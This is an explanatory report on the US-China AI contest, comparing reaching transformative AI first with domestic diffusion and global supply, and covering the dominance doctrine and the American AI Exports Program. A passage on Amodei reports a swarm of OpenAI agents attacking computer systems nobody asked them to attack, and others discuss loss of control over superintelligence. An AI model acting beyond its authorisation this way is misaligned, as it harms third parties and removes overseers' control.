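# National advantage in AI: reaching transformative capability first or supplying the world

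## The question and the terms it needs

Governments increasingly treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of national power, and American officials in particular speak of a race with China. It is much less clear what winning would take. *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), published in May by the American bank JPMorganChase, describes the two countries' strategies as "different theories of how AI competition is won". According to the bank, the United States is betting that the most capable models, the best chips and heavy private investment will give it an unassailable lead. China is betting on widespread use of cheap models that are good enough for most jobs, both throughout its own economy and across much of the developing world. Williams's *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (2026) also describes the American strategy as a bet on the most advanced models, and suggests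 that cheaper, more open models might be undercutting it.

The two countries' policies overlap more than this contrast suggests. Washington also wants to export American AI, and Chinese laboratories also try to build the best models. China's bet, as the bank calls it, is two separate bets, one on the use of AI inside China and one on the spread of Chinese AI abroad. A country could succeed at either and fail at the other.

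### Three meanings of winning

A country can win at AI by building transformative AI first, by using AI more widely at home than its rivals do, or by supplying most of the AI that other countries use. Transformative AI is, roughly, AI that matters as much as the industrial revolution did; a fuller definition follows. The three kinds of winning are separate achievements, but people often conflate them, partly because success at one may help with another.

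Suppose a laboratory in the invented country of Avaria builds a system that can do the work of a whole research institute, in any science, years before anyone else can. The government keeps it in a guarded data centre and lets only forty people use it. Belmar has no significant AI laboratories, but it buys last year's models from abroad, and soon every clinic, tax office and bus depot in the country depends on them. Corvia makes cheap chips and middling models that run in ninety foreign countries, while strict privacy laws and suspicious trade unions keep them out of most Corvian workplaces. Each country has only one of three advantages: Avaria reached the capability first, Belmar uses AI most at home, and Corvia supplies the world.

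Each claim also needs different evidence to settle it. Checking Avaria's claim requires a date and a good test of what the system can do. Checking Belmar's requires surveys of employers and productivity figures. Checking Corvia's requires sales figures, download counts and an inventory of foreign data centres.

David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, proposed a measure of supply: "If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that's winning." Kahl and Mitre quote him in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* and count five races between the United States and China. Three of them match the meanings above: the races to innovate, to bring AI into the economy and to build the world's AI infrastructure. They treat adoption by the armed forces and intelligence agencies as a separate race, though it is also a kind of use at home. It has its own obstacles, such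 as slow procurement. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which both countries would do better to avoid.

How people rank the two countries depends heavily on which of these they have in mind. Kyle Chan, in testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, said the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to computing power and the race to build human-level AI. Much of the dispute is about whether everything does come down to those two things. Some people reject the idea of a race altogether. A commentator for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argued in 2026 that there is no clear end point, and preferred to talk about winning "the AI future".

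In this report, "diffusion" means the spread of AI through a country's own economy and institutions. But Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, meant spread around the world when he told the US Senate in 2025 that America had to win a diffusion race as well as an innovation race. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) uses the word in Smith's sense, and JPMorganChase uses it in both. So a claim that China leads in diffusion might be about factories in Shenzhen or about software developers in Nairobi, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

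### Transformative AI, AGI, superintelligence and the frontier

Transformative AI is AI that changes economies and military power on the scale of the industrial revolution. This defines AI by its effects and leaves open how the system works inside. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, favoured the term because AI could have enormous effects on society without thinking as well as a person in every area. A system that ran factories very well but lacked other human abilities, such as understanding humour, might qualify.

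Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also complained, with reason, that people used "transformative" loosely. Of the four definitions they compared, one requires "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" without a threshold for what counts as radical, and another covers anything between a narrow task and superintelligence. The comparison with the industrial revolution sets a clearer and very high standard. They plotted average world output and war-making capacity over about four thousand years, and both curves turn sharply upward around the industrial revolution. They judged that electricity alone did not change civilisation as deeply. Nuclear weapons transformed war and relations between great powers, but not the rest of life.

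They add that a transformative change is one that nobody can practically reverse. Such a change need not give any country a permanent lead. The world cannot give up electricity, for example, but no country has a monopoly on it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Most definitions are variations on this, but the differences matter. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* defines AGI as matching or exceeding human performance on most cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and propose testing AI systems with the kinds of cognitive tests psychologists give people. Kahl and Mitre use the term for AI that could outthink the smartest humans, a much higher bar. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*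 (2026) criticizes a popular definition from Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, for leaving out physical tasks such as walking. That omission matters for a country whose economy depends on manufacturing.

The choice of definition can decide who has "reached AGI". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives the example of the systems that researchers tested in 2024 and 2025, which fail the educated-adult standard because they had broad knowledge but serious gaps elsewhere, above all in long-term memory. Some of them would have met a looser standard. Two governments could therefore each claim to have reached AGI first, and each be correct by its own definition.

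Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in almost every field. The American government now uses the term more broadly. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announces an executive order of 29 September that replaces "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the government's vocabulary. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order takes its definition from the existing law on AI, so the new term covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, including a spam filter. When the State Department presents Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains, as its flagship effort on Super Intelligence, it means ordinary AI.

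The frontier is the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time. It moves as better systems appear, so a model at the frontier in March can be well behind it by autumn. Analysts usually measure a model's distance from the frontier in months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes a model's score on a combined index of tests and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored as high. The lag is the time since that day. It grows daily until the trailing developer releases something better, so that developer looks closest to the frontier on the day of a launch. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Those private models may be the ones that matter for who builds transformative AI first, and outsiders know little about them.

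### The AI stack

Someone who asks a chatbot to translate a letter is using the products of several industries. Together, these products make up the AI stack, the layers that an AI service needs.

Chips are the second layer from the bottom, above the electricity supply. AI needs many specialised processors, and no country makes them alone. American companies lead in design, Taiwan in advanced manufacturing, the Netherlands in the lithography machines that print the circuits, and Japan in many of the materials. China dominates the supply of many of the minerals and chemicals that go into the chips. The next layer up consists of the data centres that house the chips and the cloud companies that rent out their computing power. Few firms that use AI own the machines it runs on.

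The next layer is the model, the program that does the translating. It relies on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training it on data. Applications turn a model into something people can use, such as a customer service agent, a coding assistant or a tool for reading X-rays. Standards connect the layers. Some are technical specifications that let one company's product work with another's. Others are rules about safety or responsibility. Many of these are unfinished, such as rules on who is responsible for mistakes made by AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf, beyond answering questions).

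American Global Strategies (2026), a consultancy that wants the United States to win "the race for global adoption", treats the whole stack, from chips to applications, as a single product. Customers often combine parts from different countries. Airbnb, an American company, relies heavily on a model from China's Alibaba for its customer service agent, according to Brookings. Munga describes Sunflower, a Ugandan language model built on another Alibaba model. Its developer switched to a Google model for newer work because the Google model needed less computing power to run and could fit on a phone. Such combinations make Sacks's 80 percent harder to measure, since it is not obvious whose stack a hospital would be using if it ran a Chinese model on American chips in a local data centre.

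### Open-weight and closed models

Developers release models in two main ways. A closed model runs only on servers that its developer controls or authorises, and customers use it over the internet, usually for a fee. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are closed models. An open-weight model has weights that anybody can download, alter and run on their own machines. Most leading Chinese laboratories have released open-weight models, though some have begun to hold back their best ones. American companies also release open-weight models. The developer of a fully open-source model publishes the code and information about the training data as well as the weights, so that others can study how the model was made or even rebuild it.

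The practical differences depend on where the model runs.

| | Who runs it | Who can see what the user enters | Who earns money from running it | Who decides when it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | The developer, or a cloud company it authorises | Whoever runs it | The developer, and any cloud company involved | The developer |
| Open-weight model on the user's own machines | The user | The user | Whoever sold the user machines and electricity | The user |
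| Open-weight model through a hosting company | The hosting company | The hosting company | The hosting company | The hosting company, though the user can change hosts |

A company can use a Chinese open-weight model without sending data to China, though people often assume otherwise. Data does go to China when someone uses the Chinese developer's own app or online service. But a bank that downloads the same model and runs it on its own computers need not send data anywhere. The developer cannot switch off the bank's copy, although it can decline to publish the next version.

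A country can supply a large share of the world's AI models and earn rather little from them. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reported that Fireworks, a hosting company, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the words and word fragments that models read and write), twice the volume that OpenAI's paid interface for software developers had handled at the end of March. The firms that trained the models may receive none of the revenue from this use. According to Brookings, Chinese companies give the model away and let other people build on it, then try to make up for this by charging for support and for fitting it into a customer's systems. JPMorganChase found that openness still brings developers lower returns, and gives this as one reason why some Chinese firms have tightened access.

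### What an advantage consists of

Countries want to win in AI because of the benefits they expect, usually called "advantage." These are income, military strength, and leverage, the ability to get other states to act as one wishes.

Income includes what a country's firms earn by selling AI and what its whole economy gains by using it, which is how Belmar gets rich without exporting anything. Income is also the one form of advantage that rivals can enjoy together, since productivity can rise in China without falling in America. Military strength, by contrast, matters mainly relative to other countries. If two hostile neighbours both double the accuracy of their missiles, neither has gained on the other, and both may be less safe.

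One country's leverage over another depends on what the other can do without. In 2025 China restricted exports of critical minerals that the AI supply chain needs, and JPMorganChase observed that Washington has been reluctant to retaliate while it still depends on Chinese inputs. China did not need the best AI model to have this leverage. Large sales do not guarantee leverage either, because customers may be able to switch suppliers quickly.

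### The state of play

As of early December 2026, the strongest publicly available models are American. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison on 3 December. The best open-weight model was Chinese, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot, and it matched the level an American closed model had reached about three months earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was further back. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had similarly judged in July that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, though behind the American frontier. The order can vary by task. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported the same month that a new Kimi model had beaten the best from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding, which is programming what users see on a screen.

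## The case for getting there first

In most industries a lead of three months is worth little. A phone maker with a better camera has a good Christmas, and then its rivals copy the camera. People who want the United States to build transformative AI before China think AI will be different, because AI can do the research that leads to better AI. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, collected what such people have written and call their view the dominance doctrine. It rests on four premises:

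1. AI that automates AI research turns a lead of months into a large gap in capability.
2. Such a gap yields military, cyber and economic superiority.
3. Rivals can neither catch up nor stop the leader in time.
4. The leading state keeps control of what it built.

If all four are true, the first state to reach transformative capability can dominate every other, and it hardly matters which country's AI products were more popular abroad.

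### How the argument works

So far, the supply of human experts has helped to limit the speed of AI research. Holders of the doctrine expect AI systems to take over most or all of that work. Progress would then depend on the systems' skill at AI research, which would keep improving. The result would be rapid, self-reinforcing progress, known as an intelligence explosion. Shortages of chips and electricity could slow it, but according to Amadori and colleagues, holders of the doctrine argue that AI could help ease these shortages too, for example by designing faster and more efficient chips.

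A lead of months can become a large gap in capability even if the follower never falls further behind in time. Suppose Avaria, the invented country with the advanced laboratory, is six months ahead of Corvia. Its AI takes over the laboratory's research and makes it ten times as fast. Six months later Corvia's AI does the same, but by then Avaria has done research that would once have taken five years. Corvia now moves just as fast and stays six months behind, but six months now covers as much research as five years did before.

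Holders of the doctrine usually also expect the gap to keep widening until nobody can close it. An Anthropic pitch to investors, which Amadori and colleagues quote, predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The years it named have now arrived. The prediction also depends on the leader having something the follower cannot copy, such as many more chips, because otherwise a follower who takes the same path six months later stays six months behind.

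Under premise 2, the leader has to turn its research into military and economic capabilities that other states fear or want. Amadori and colleagues list what people who hold the doctrine have in mind: drone swarms, new biological weapons, missile defences, factories that run without workers, cyberattacks that could leave an enemy unable to retaliate, and "fog-of-war machines", which would stop commanders trusting anything they heard from the battlefield.

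Building all this takes time, during which rivals could do their own research, steal the leader's model or bomb its data centres. According to premise 3, the leader will become too strong to stop before any of that works. It could then make its position permanent by forcing other countries, by threat or by attack, to shut down their AI programmes.

Finally, the AI has to do what the leading state wants. Amadori and colleagues contrast the dominance doctrine with what they call the extinction doctrine. Holders of both expect AI to become similarly powerful at a similar speed, but those who hold the extinction doctrine think people will lose control of superintelligence. If they are right, it makes little difference which country builds it. The US government would also need some authority over the private companies that own the most capable American models before it could use their lead. Amadori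 and colleagues add that the winning state might not remain stable at home.

### From Bostrom to Aschenbrenner

The doctrine's central concept, decisive strategic advantage, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It means a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he asked whether the first project to build superintelligence would gain such a lead, and thought the answer depended largely on how quickly AI went from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If this took days or weeks, the leading project would probably finish before the next one had started. If it took decades, several projects would be under way at once. If it took months or years, either outcome was possible.

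A project that used its advantage to suppress all competitors might create what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. This could be a tyranny or a democratic world government. Bostrom feared that a race would lead developers to neglect safety. He favoured collaboration and did not urge any country to try to create a singleton.

Ten years later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew a different lesson. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that the United States must reach superintelligence before China. At the time, he could still describe the best Chinese models as no better than those of second-tier American laboratories, and he thought the Chinese Communist Party had not yet grasped the importance of AGI.

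Aschenbrenner's main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet the American-led coalition beat it in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, including guided weapons, better sensors and early stealth aircraft.

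Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would give as large an advantage as the coalition had over Iraq. The Gulf War is good evidence of what a 20-year lead is worth, but it doesn't show that AI could produce one in two years. Aschenbrenner based that claim on a forecast of billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night.

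Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of only months might be enough if it came during an intelligence explosion. In that time, AI could go from roughly human level to far beyond it, leaving one country with superintelligence and the other without. The leading country would not need to re-equip its army first. He suggested that it could perhaps shut down the other side's forces with superhuman hacking, or use small swarms of drones to threaten every opposing leader with instant death.

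China has nuclear weapons that could destroy Los Angeles, which makes it hard to coerce. But such weapons protect a weaker state only if some of them would survive a surprise attack and reach their targets. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would probably undermine both conditions. Better sensors could find even the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers on land. Millions of mouse-sized drones could cross the border and sabotage the weapons. Automated factories could then build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. He cited an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, 99 percent of which Israel and its allies stopped, as a hint of what missile defence can do. Those missiles weren't nuclear, though, and the same success rate against 300 nuclear missiles would still let three through, which would be a catastrophe.

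Aschenbrenner did not think America's lead was safe. In ten years China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total, so it could probably build the largest data centres faster. It could also steal the algorithms, whose essentials someone could explain in an hour's phone call. A thief who stole a model's weights could start an intelligence explosion without first training a model. So Aschenbrenner treated premise 3, that rivals cannot catch up, as something the United States had to make true. He wanted the government to lock down the laboratories and keep the big data centres at home.

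He also wanted a long lead because it would help keep AI under control. A country two years ahead could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure it could trust its systems, which a country only two months ahead would not dare to do. He dismissed an early treaty as fanciful because either side could gain so much by secretly breaking it. In his plan, once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer to stay out of China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of AI if China accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI.

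### Who makes the argument now

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, is one of the fullest recent versions of this argument. It describes two futures for 2028, by which time the company expects transformative AI. In the future it hopes for, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. That lead would be four to eight times the gap Raschka found in December between American closed models and the best Chinese open-weight one. In the future it fears, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China more than makes up the difference by putting them to use faster.

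Anthropic expects computing power to make the lead last. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments, find more improvements and train better models, which then help with the next round of research. A follower cannot easily copy this advantage in chips. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts the computing power produced by the Chinese chipmaker Huawei at 4 percent of that produced by America's Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027.

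Chinese laboratories have nevertheless stayed close. Anthropic attributes this to smuggled chips, data centres rented outside China, and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. It wants Washington to close off all three. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this, since the Chinese laboratories are its competitors.

Anthropic takes a milder view of victory than Aschenbrenner, rejecting the idea of a finish line after which one side has won for good. It names four fronts in the competition: model capability, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability while AI upends the economy. Capability comes first, but it "alone is not sufficient".

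Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks AI has already begun to speed up its own development, as premise 1 requires. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He wants to slow this down, but by no more than American companies' lead over Chinese ones. He also does not assume that AI will stay under human control. He describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, and warns that a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage.

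Amodei's case for holding China back depends on timing. In a January essay, he wrote that China was several years behind in mass-producing advanced chips, and that the critical period for building a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would very likely fall within those years (reported in SiliconANGLE, 2026). China might make plenty of good chips afterwards, but if premise 3 is right, that would be too late.

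The US government talks more about winning than about why a win would last. President Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that American documents would call AI "super intelligence", and he promised to encourage the technology instead of reining it in, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*. He objected that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. A week later he signed an order changing the name.

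On the same day, six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact to police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, wrote that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. Trump also said that day that AI would eclipse the Industrial Revolution, which is much closer to the idea of transformative AI than the order's own definition. ABC News reported in *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) that in October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to keep America in the lead.

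None of this commits the government to the four premises. The order changes a name, and the accord is about safety. In September Trump posted the doctrine's conclusion, that whoever wins AI wins, but not its premises. Leavy (2026) quotes the remark with approval in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The government also promotes exports of American AI, so it is evidently not relying only on getting there first.

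### The defensive version

When American officials do give a reason for being first, it is often defensive. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said in June that the "biggest risk" with AI was China getting ahead. Two days later Senator Jim Banks said the United States must not lose the race to its biggest adversary, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*. A country can hold this view without wishing to dominate anyone, because it believes that if it isn't first, a rival will be. Amodei (2026) expresses this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

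The defensive case for getting there first requires fewer assumptions. An adviser making it only has to show that a rival's lead might do serious harm, while one who promises a president dominance has to show that an American lead would be wide, usable, lasting and under control.

| Premise | For a country to dominate others | For a rival's lead to be dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Gap in capability | It must be far ahead in most things that matter | It could be ahead in a single skill, such as hacking |
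| 2. Superiority | It must be able to defeat any rival, even one with nuclear weapons | It must be able to do serious damage |
| 3. No catching up | It must stay ahead until nobody can stop it | It must be ahead for long enough to use the skill |
| 4. Control | It must control its AI | It need not, since an AI that escaped control could harm everyone |

Anthropic's example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Anthropic argues, the Chinese government could have used it to get deeper into critical American infrastructure. This argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, and a fairly short lead might be enough if it gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic gave the model to selected partners in April, and the Firefox browser's developers used it to fix more security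 bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025.

Amodei warns of two dangers if China leads in AI. Chinese projects will risk losing control of their AI, he writes in a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), and if they keep control they will be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. The second danger still depends on a strong form of premise 2, since it is domination and not just damage.

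The defensive version of the argument also requires much less confidence in the dominance doctrine. A minister who gives the doctrine a one-in-ten chance of being right would be foolish to build a national strategy on the hope of ruling the world, but might spend a good deal to avoid a one-in-ten chance of being ruled by somebody else, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. This reasoning can fail if racing makes a war or a serious accident more likely, because the minister has to weigh that added risk against the one being avoided.

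The case for getting there first also requires that the rival be able to build the technology and likely to misuse it. Anthropic says China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented laboratories trying to build frontier AI, and points to the surveillance of ethnic minorities in Xinjiang as a sign of how the Chinese government would use it. Being first must also remain an advantage if the rival succeeds a little later. Finally, the two sides must be unable to agree to hold back, because if they could, neither would need to be first.

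Beijing can make the same argument about Washington. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead could make Chinese leaders think they were running out of time to act. Aschenbrenner also expected that each side would be strongly tempted to disable its rival's data centres before the rival's lead became permanent.

### Why foreign sales come second

Someone who accepts all four premises has little reason to worry about who sells the most AI today. Corvia's middling models run in ninety countries. Suppose Avaria offers those countries a system that can design a new drug in a week, and Corvia cannot match it for years. Corvia's customers will probably switch, even if switching is difficult, because those who stay will lose business to those who leave. If price is the obstacle, Avaria can afford to undercut Corvia. Aschenbrenner thought the leaders' economies might grow by tens of percent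 a year and would leave everyone else's far behind within a decade. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could ultimately order Corvia to stop supplying AI.

Corvia cannot recover in this way, because its customers cannot give it a capability that it failed to build. But it can use their payments to buy chips, so even a firm believer in the four premises has to care about sales as a source of funds. Anthropic counts revenue among the main advantages that American laboratories have over Chinese ones.

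The premises imply that a leader can win back lost markets later, and this fits both Aschenbrenner's chapter and Anthropic's paper, though neither says it outright. Aschenbrenner wanted the laboratories to work for American defence, and scoffed at the idea of securing peace with "the best AI girlfriend apps". Anthropic calls the capability of models a primary driver of adoption and distribution, which implies that the best models attract customers. It hopes for a future in which Chinese AI companies have hardly any foreign market outside a few autocracies.

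How long the United States can put off selling its AI abroad depends on the size of its lead. In the future Anthropic fears, Chinese models are only months behind, and cheap Chinese models and data centres spread through poorer countries and give Beijing influence there. So Anthropic also wants the United States to export its AI now and deny Chinese companies a foothold. Leavy gives supply even more weight. He names two ways to win, reaching superintelligence first or owning the ecosystem everyone else builds on, and does not rank them.

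### Which premises are in dispute

Critics dispute all four premises, though most concentrate on one or two. Some doubt that automated research will open a large gap, because AI may be slow to improve itself and followers may easily copy the leader. Amadori and colleagues describe a large camp, the "replacement doctrine," that generally expects slower progress. Its members think AI will take over much human work without letting one country prevail over all others, so they also reject premise 2.

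Bauschard also questions how a better model becomes military power, since producing drones still requires finding minerals, building factories and training engineers. On premise 3, he asks whether a lead would outlast the next model release, and cites a warning that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before the lead became durable. He also questions the assumption that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. Holders of the extinction doctrine press this last objection hardest. They largely accept the dominance doctrine's claims about the speed and power of AI, but deny that any government would stay in control of it.

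## The case for supplying the world

If a lead in capability is unlikely to last, a country might gain a more durable advantage from having customers abroad. A ministry that has spent three years building its tax system on one country's technology is unlikely to switch just because another country's model scores four points higher on a test.

The argument for supplying the world starts with foreign sales, which bring income and scale. Scale attracts developers, who build products that work with the supplier's own, and it helps make the supplier's technical choices the standard. Users then find it hard to leave. Their dependence gives the supplier's government influence over them and denies that influence to its rivals.

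### From sales to influence

Corvia is the invented country whose cheap chips and middling models run in ninety others. Designing a new chip costs its main chip company two billion dollars however many it sells, so each chip costs much less when the company sells to ninety countries instead of one. Programmers abroad learn Corvian software because that is where the jobs are. In Dovania, one of the ninety, a small firm sells hospitals a surgery-scheduling program that runs only on Corvian chips. Ten years later Avaria offers Dovania's health ministry a better system, but the ministry declines because it would have to rewrite two hundred programs and retrain its staff. When Corvia then asks Dovania to keep Avarian firms out of its telephone network, the government takes into account that its hospitals depend on Corvia.

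The ministry might answer differently if Avaria's system could design a new drug in a week, so the case for supplying the world is strongest if the best AI stays only somewhat better than the second best.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, makes nearly every step of the argument in *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, starting with chips. In 2024, American customers accounted for 19.2 percent of world demand for semiconductors, but American companies had 50.4 percent of the market and made about three-quarters of their sales abroad. If they could sell only at home, their sales would be at most two-fifths of their 2024 level.

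Its main example of how scale attracts developers is CUDA, the software programmers use to run code on Nvidia's chips. PyTorch, the most popular machine learning library, is free, but the institute points out that it relies on CUDA, so a student in Jakarta who learns PyTorch has a reason to want an Nvidia chip. This is good evidence that free software can help sell hardware, though PyTorch also runs on chips from Nvidia's competitors.

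The institute's example of a standard is GSM, Europe's standard for mobile phones, which was competing with an American one, CDMA, around 2000. The institute thinks CDMA was the better technology, but more companies adopted GSM, which had more than 90 percent of the market by 2014. But the world's adoption of GSM did not keep European companies ahead. Later phones in the GSM family used CDMA techniques, for which the American company Qualcomm collected royalties, and Finland's Nokia lost its lead in handsets to Apple and Samsung.

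### The American version

David Sacks's target, 80 percent of the world on the American stack, is a market share. Jensen Huang made a similar case in 2025 as Nvidia's chief executive. He wanted American AI technology to become the world's standard, much as the dollar is, and he also wanted to sell more chips.

Brad Smith of Microsoft made this argument to a Senate committee in May 2025, describing an innovation race and a diffusion race. He said the biggest factor in whether America or China won would be whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely. Whoever reached customers first would be hard to displace, he said, giving the example of Huawei, the Chinese company that built 5G mobile networks in many countries before American officials had much to offer instead. Microsoft rents out computing power around the world and would be among the main beneficiaries if Washington took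 his advice.

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 and made exports one of its three pillars. The plan warned that countries America failed to supply would turn to its rivals. On 23 July President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. It commits the United States both to leading at the frontier and to getting the world to adopt American AI and standards, to "strengthen relationships with our allies and secure our continued technological dominance". It also aims to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. A White House summary released the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies*, repeats these aims.

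### How the American AI Exports Program works

The order created the American AI Exports Program, now called the American SI Exports Program after Trump changed the terminology. Companies form consortia to assemble "full-stack" packages, which include everything a foreign buyer needs for an AI service. The Commerce Department decides which packages serve the national interest, and American diplomats offer those to foreign governments and companies.

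Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said the packages had to be complete because foreign governments, particularly in poorer countries, struggled to navigate the many products of American firms, while Chinese companies sold turnkey packages that were easy to understand. *Promoting the Stack*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, reports his remarks and suggests another reason. A country that buys only chips from America can run Chinese models on them, and a full package makes that less likely.

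Commerce announced its call for proposals on 16 March 2026. In *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), William Kimmitt, the under secretary for international trade, said America's continued leadership in AI depended on "our ability to export our AI to allies around the world". The rules followed in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A "pre-set" consortium makes a standing offer and doesn't need to have a particular buyer in mind. Its package must cover five layers. Unlike the layers of the AI stack described earlier, these leave out electricity and include data and security.

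| Layer | What it includes | Main rule on who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services | At least 51 percent of the hardware's value should come from manufacturing in the United States |
| Data | Systems for collecting, moving and labelling data | No supplier from a "country of concern", chiefly China |
| Models | AI models and systems | The model's owner must be at least 51 percent American |
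| Security | Protection of the models and systems | No supplier from a country of concern |
| Applications | Products for a use such as farming, medicine or tax collection | No supplier from a country of concern |

The hardware rule gives Commerce discretion. A package that meets the 51 percent threshold is presumed to have enough American content, but Commerce can still reject it, and can accept a package that falls short. Commerce may need to accept such packages because the threshold depends on where hardware is made, and Taiwan makes many of the most advanced chips that American companies design.

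The rule on models has an exception for open-weight ones. An American firm that handles the deployment, security and support itself can offer a French open-weight model, for instance, but not a Chinese one. Foreign companies can join a consortium, and in exceptional cases one of them can be the main supplier of hardware or models as a "National Champion Enterprise", but only in its home country. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, gives the example of the French developer Mistral supplying the model in a package for France.

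A consortium that Commerce approves can get help from American diplomats, faster review of its export licences, and a referral to the government's lenders. The International Trade Administration does not guarantee any of this support or that the consortium will find a buyer.

The lenders have a lot of money, but not specifically for AI. By the America First Policy Institute's figures, the Export-Import Bank could lend about $100 billion more as of September 2025, though its chair had minerals, nuclear energy and natural gas in mind. The International Development Finance Corporation can invest up to $205 billion over six years, but has never committed more than $12 billion in a single year. The Trade and Development Agency, which pays for feasibility studies, had a budget of $87 million for 2026. America's five largest builders of AI infrastructure planned to spend between $660 billion and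 $690 billion that year. The institute wants the government to reserve about $75 billion for the programme, because it doubts that current incentives will persuade large firms to take part.

The programme has moved slowly. Trump's order gave Commerce 90 days to set it up, but companies could not apply until April 2026, and Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the rollout as delayed and sometimes confused. Consortia had submitted 78 applications by the end of June, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) quotes David Fogel, a Commerce official, calling the contest with China "a race America has to win", and reports him saying that the department had expected a third as many applications. GPPi notes that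 former Commerce officials had expected far more than 78.

Commerce named the first 33 consortia on 16 November. One is led by Salesforce, an American business software company. It is selling AI agents that run on Salesforce's own models and other companies', on a cloud service hosted on American infrastructure (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). A second phase opened on 30 November for applications from "on-demand" consortia, which form around a single deal and need to supply only the layers that the deal requires.

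Several analysts doubt that the programme will produce many sales that would not have happened anyway. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, want the administration to stop using it to approve deals that industry would pursue regardless, and to use it as a tool of statecraft instead. GPPi observes that American AI companies already seem to sell abroad without much trouble, so the government might claim credit for their ordinary business. The best reply, in *Promoting the Stack*, is that companies may neglect poorer countries because there is less money to make there, while Washington cares about those countries for other reasons. If so, new customers in places such as Kenya would be much better evidence that the programme works than more sales in Germany.

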